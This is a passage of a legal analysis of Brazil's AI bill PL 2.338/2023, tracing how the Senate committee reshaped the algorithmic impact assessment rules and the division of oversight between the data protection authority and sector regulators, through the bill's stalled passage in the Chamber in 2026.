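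Facial recognition also shows how the two documents could conflict. To find out whether a system makes more mistakes with Black people, assessors normally need test images with information about race. But data protection favours collecting as little sensitive data as possible, and article 19 of the draft itself requires techniques that minimise the use of personal data. For biometric systems used by public bodies, article 21 also prohibits processing data on race, colour or ethnicity unless a law expressly provides for it. Article 24 requires tests for discriminatory effects but doesn't expressly authorise the use of racial data in them. A public body's impact assessment could therefore call for a test that its data protection report advises against. The commission probably didn't intend to block tests for racism, and an express exception for testing would remove the doubt.

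A joint document would make many apparent conflicts between the report and the assessment easier to resolve. For example, an employer's report might find a low risk of leaks while its assessment finds a high risk of unfairly rejecting applicants. Both findings can be correct, and putting them in one document would at least make it harder for the employer to show an inspector only the reassuring one.

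### Which authority reads which document

Under the jurists' draft, the competent authority receives every assessment, while the ANPD receives a report only if it asks for one. Neither has an express duty to pass documents to the other. The draft requires the competent authority to coordinate with the regulators of specific sectors, but the ANPD supervises personal data in every sector, so it isn't obviously one of them.

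Machado and colleagues warn that an AI regulator separate from the data protection authority (ANPD) would fragment the rules. Both authorities might regulate the same governance mechanisms, or punish a company for the same conduct, which could lead to court challenges. Machado and colleagues prefer giving the ANPD responsibility for AI, and they cite a joint opinion in which two European data protection bodies recommended the equivalent arrangement.

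An employer could be punished twice for the same misuse of applicants' data. The LGPD's fines have the same limits as the draft's, so each authority could impose the maximum. Article 36 of the draft reduces this risk by requiring the AI authority to consider administrative sanctions for the same unlawful act, but only those that have already become final, so it helps only if the ANPD has finished its case first.

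The ANPD's case for a single authority is weaker, and the ANPD has an obvious interest in it. Machado and colleagues argue that identifying discrimination by AI necessarily means assessing the risks of processing sensitive personal data, which is the ANPD's field. But the draft's definition of discrimination includes gender, age and social class, none of which is on the LGPD's list of sensitive data. The water company's system could also give poorer districts a worse supply without processing any personal data, and expertise in data protection would be of limited help in that case.

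The ANPD's leading role does not guarantee that it will read both documents. Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs* reported that the Senate made the ANPD coordinator of the AI regulation system. But the text that Data Privacy Brasil quotes from the Chamber's proceedings requires developers to share their assessments with the authority for their sector. A bank's assessment would then go to its financial regulator, and the ANPD would still have to request the data protection report on the same system.

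## How the Senate's temporary committee changed the requirement

The Senate's temporary committee on AI, the CTIA, kept the algorithmic impact assessment but rewrote most of the rules for it. Its rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, produced at least six versions of the bill between April and December 2024. The June version sets out the assessment in articles 25 to 31. Gomes revised the bill four more times before the Senate voted, so the Senate text may differ from the June version on any of the points below.

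### From the April text to the vote

Gomes's office presented a preliminary text on 24 April 2024. The research institute ITS Rio finished its comments, *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024), two weeks later and covered only a few points because the deadline was short. Gomes's formal report followed in June, and by 18 June senators had filed 49 further amendments (Senado Federal, *Pauta da 16ª Reunião*, 2024). On 1 July the committee scheduled a hearing on the preliminary assessment and the criteria for high risk (Senado Federal, *Pauta da 17ª Reunião*, 2024). Three days later Gomes read out a revised version.

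The committee was due to consider that version on 9 July but postponed it. In September it held another hearing, on self-regulation, with speakers from the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) and a technology trade council in Washington. Gomes presented new versions on 28 November, 3 December and 5 December, and the committee approved the last one the day he presented it. The full Senate passed it on 10 December with one change of wording, in article 44, and four senators recorded their opposition. These dates come from the bill's procedural history, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023).

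Brasil de Fato attributed one failed attempt to hold the committee vote to lobbying by technology companies and the CNI, and to resistance from the right. On 3 December, the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil called the industry's manoeuvres extremely worrying in its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024). It supported the 28 November version for keeping the risk-based approach, but regretted setbacks for workers' rights. Its endorsement doesn't cover the two revisions that followed.

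### Who has to assess

Article 12 of the June version closes a gap in the jurists' draft, which required only the provider to classify a system. Both the developer and the *aplicador* (the deployer, meaning the person or body that uses the system) must now carry out a preliminary assessment before they market or use it. Developers of general-purpose systems must also consider reasonably expected uses, not just the purposes they indicate. AI agents must keep their preliminary assessments for five years, whatever the degree of risk. However, sectoral regulators may simplify or waive the preliminary assessment, so the gap could reopen in some industries.

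The committee replaced the draft's "operator" with "deployer", which removes the clash with the LGPD's use of "operator". But *fornecedor*, the jurists' term for the provider, now means a supplier that distributes a system for others to operate. Developers, suppliers and deployers are all "AI agents", and article 25 still requires AI agents to carry out the impact assessment without dividing the work among them. If a hospital buys a diagnostic system through a reseller, the developer, the reseller and the hospital could each have to assess it.

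Two senators tried to shorten that chain. Oliveira, in *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*, proposed to place the duty on "suppliers and/or developers", and Jesus (2024) proposed the same wording because he objected to duplicated duties. The objection is reasonable, since the hospital would otherwise have to repeat work that only the developer can do well. But the amendment would exempt the hospital entirely. Dividing the work between the developer and the hospital would avoid the duplication and still cover how the hospital uses the system.

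Senado Federal records show that Gomes accepted both amendments in part in his July version and that the committee's final report kept that result. They don't show which parts he accepted. The duty in the Senate text is therefore probably narrower than in the June version, but partial acceptance doesn't show that deployers are exempt from it.

The June version also gives some deployers better access to information. Under article 33, developers that offer general-purpose or generative models as a service must cooperate with the other AI agents to reduce risks. An employer whose hiring filter runs on such a model could rely on this duty, but a hospital with a specialised tumour detector probably couldn't, so it would still have to negotiate for the test data.

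### Which systems count as high-risk

Several changes to the high-risk list affect who needs an assessment. Health applications now count as high-risk only where there is a relevant risk to people's physical and mental integrity, which should exclude a clinic's appointment scheduler. Article 16 exempts "intermediate technologies" that neither influence nor determine a decision. A program that only converts CVs into a standard format would probably be exempt, but one that ranked them would not.

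Gomes also removed most biometric identification from the list, leaving mainly systems that recognise emotions. He reasoned that the mass use of biometric identification had shown that it generally couldn't cause significant harm. This is a weak argument, because a widely used system can still make more mistakes with some groups than with others. The June version partly compensates by prohibiting real-time remote identification in public spaces, with exceptions mostly for criminal cases, and by requiring an impact assessment before public bodies use biometric systems. But a shop that uses facial recognition to identify its customers might not need an assessment.

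The June version added large-scale, automated recommendation of content designed to maximise the time people spend on a service, but the report the committee approved in December took social media algorithms off the list, according to a bulletin from the federal prosecutors' association, ANPR (2024). At the opposition's request, Gomes also removed risk to the integrity of information, freedom of expression, the democratic process and political pluralism from the criteria for classifying systems, Brasil de Fato reported. These deletions relieve the platforms of an automatic duty to assess their recommendation systems and remove the most obvious ground for imposing one later. An authority might still use another criterion, such as the number of people affected, to impose that duty.

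Mendes had wanted an exhaustive list of high-risk uses so that companies could know whether theirs counted. Article 16 of the June version instead calls the list "illustrative" and lets sectoral regulators specify uses that are or aren't high-risk. Senator Carlos Viana, who chaired the committee, had proposed removing the authority's power to update the list. Gomes rejected this because new uses of AI appear faster than Congress can legislate. That is a good reason to let regulators add items, but it doesn't explain why a company should have to guess whether an unlisted use already counts.

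### The missing item on credit

The April text omitted credit rating. Under the jurists' draft, credit rating was a listed use, so the lender had to carry out an assessment. The consumer association Idec (2024) objected to the omission in its comments of 8 May.

The June report is inconsistent about credit rating. Viana had also proposed taking it off the high-risk list, and Gomes refused, writing that credit rating systems undeniably have relevant consequences for people and should remain high-risk. Yet credit rating isn't among the thirteen items in article 14 of the bill attached to his report. Perhaps Gomes thought that another item covered it, most likely the one on eligibility for "private and public services" that are considered essential.

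The lender could argue that a personal loan is not an essential service, and that the jurists would not have needed to list credit separately if essential services included it. A rejected applicant would reply that Gomes, the rapporteur, expressly intended to keep credit on the list, and that the list is only illustrative. The applicant has the better argument about Gomes's intent, though the lender's reading of his text is defensible. A financial regulator could decide the question either way, since article 16 gives sectoral regulators the leading role on technical questions in their own markets.

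The committee changed the list again after June, so neither argument can be relied on without checking the text now before the Chamber. If that list still omits credit, adding it would take a few words and spare lenders and applicants this dispute.

### The lender's assessment under the June rules

If credit rating does count as high-risk, the lender is both developer and deployer, and its obligations change as follows.

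| Question | Decisive words or rule in the June version | Compared with the jurists' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who is obliged | "AI agents", now including suppliers | Stricter |
| When | Throughout the "life cycle", which begins with conception | Clearer, but no deadline before launch |
| Who may perform it | People with the "necessary" knowledge | Looser: no functional independence |
| Content | A plan with "targets and responsibilities" for residual risks | Stricter on planning, looser on tests |
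| Participation | "Whenever possible", from the first assessment | Stricter |
| Publicity | The "conclusions" are public | Looser: no minimum contents |
| Updates | At least after "significant changes" to the system | Stricter |
| Sharing with the authority | "Developers" must share their assessments | Looser for deployers |

Article 29 requires the lender to carry out the assessment throughout the system's life cycle, which article 4 defines as starting with conception and planning. The lender would therefore have to begin the assessment before launch, but it isn't clear that it would have to finish a first version by then. A lender that launched with the assessment half done would keep some of the defence it had under the jurists' draft.

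Article 26 adds regulatory knowledge to the assessors' qualifications but drops the requirement of functional independence. That requirement was vague, but it gave inspectors a basis for questions. Now a manager responsible for selling loans could supervise the assessors without breaking any express rule. The authority may still require outside assessors in some cases. The June version defines them as external to the AI agents, not only to the provider, so a hospital's own staff would no longer qualify.

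The June version partly makes up for the lost independence with stronger audit powers. The authority may audit systems itself, order an external and independent audit, and accredit institutions to receive data for audits, subject to confidentiality. These powers partly meet what Azevedo and colleagues asked for in 2023. An audit after a complaint can expose a bad assessment, but it can't help applicants the system has already refused.

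The committee kept the four steps of the method and the rule on "incipient, incomplete or speculative" evidence. It cut the minimum contents from nine items to seven, removing the process and results of tests, including those for discrimination, and the express justification of residual risk. Article 18 separately requires tests of reliability and robustness, and logs that can reveal discriminatory results, but only with "reasonable efforts". Sectoral regulators may relax these duties.

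Under the June rules, the lender must still estimate the likelihood of harm and the number of people affected, which it can hardly do without some kind of test. But it could record only its overall average and leave out the gap between applicants from the outskirts and others. An inspector who objected would have to rely on the general duty to assess risks to fundamental rights. However, the lender needs a more concrete plan for the remaining risks. For example, it might have to commit to cutting its rate of wrongful refusals on the outskirts from 8% to 6% within a year, and name the person responsible. This is arguably more useful than a well-written justification for leaving the rate at 8%, though the lender sets its own target.

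The committee's version improves the requirement most on public participation. Article 28 reverses the jurists' default for the first assessment, which must include public participation by the affected groups, especially vulnerable ones, whenever possible and according to the risk and the organisation's size. The authorities may exempt some companies or allow a simpler procedure. A reluctant company could easily use "whenever possible" as an excuse, but a lender with thousands of applicants from one part of a city would struggle to show that it couldn't find any of them.

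An amendment on definitions could have undone some of this. In the June version, an affected person is anyone on whom a system has a direct or indirect impact. Amin, in *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*, wanted to limit the term to people who suffer serious harm as a direct result of the system. A family that loses a house because the lender refused one of its members might not qualify, since its loss is indirect. The narrower definition would also make it hard to invite affected people to help with a first assessment, because nobody yet knows who will be seriously harmed.

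The rules on publication are shorter and weaker. Article 31 makes the assessment's conclusions public, subject to trade secrets and further regulation, but it no longer lists what they must include. Until the authority issued rules on this, the lender could try to publish a single paragraph. The public database of high-risk systems remains.

The new trigger for updates is a useful addition, as a significant change to the system now requires the assessment to be reviewed even if the next periodic update isn't due. It is less certain whether this covers the lender's move from personal loans to mortgages, because the text refers to changes in the *system* and the lender might use the same model for both. The better reading is that a new purpose counts as a significant change, since the whole classification depends on purpose. Three provisions deal with how often assessments must be updated.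 One has the central authority set the interval, another has sectoral regulators set it, and the third has the central authority set it in collaboration with those regulators, so the lender might wait some time to find out how often it must update.

As a developer, the lender must share its preliminary and impact assessments with the authority. The June version does not expressly require this of a hospital that only deploys a system, so the authority might see the vendor's assessment but never the hospital's. Under the later wording quoted by Data Privacy Brasil, a bank's assessment would go to its financial regulator, which should understand default rates better than a general AI authority but may know less about discrimination.

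The June version also makes it clearer that a private lender need not discontinue a system when it can't reduce a risk. The duty to discontinue remains in the article on public bodies, and a new paragraph extends that article to companies that run public services, which would be unnecessary if the article already covered every private company.

### The bill in the Chamber

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025. On 29 April, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, named the members of a special committee to report on it (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025). Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy from Paraíba, became the rapporteur.

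Industry and civil society kept pressing for changes. The industry federation of Minas Gerais (FIEMG, 2025) studied the Senate text and asked for clear rules that promote innovation without compromising safety or fundamental rights. In October 2025 Data Privacy Brasil offered the special committee a redraft of the bill, with a separate chapter on impact assessments. The lawyers' institute IAB had already described the July 2024 version as extremely complex. That criticism is fair for the assessment rules at least, because a company may need the central authority's general norms, its own regulator's exceptions and a regulation still to be issued before it knows what to write in its assessment.

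Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reports that Motta postponed the Chamber's vote on 9 June 2026, saying that its text was still being prepared and that progress depended on prior talks with the Senate. The unfinished text was Ribeiro's report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). An agreement between the two houses would save time because, under article 65 of the Constitution, a bill that the Chamber amends goes back to the Senate, along with any change to the assessment rules.

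*Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (PB Agora, 2026) reported on 25 August that Ribeiro, still the rapporteur, was keeping the bill on his agenda during the election campaign. The bill was still before the Chamber in October 2026, the month of the elections.
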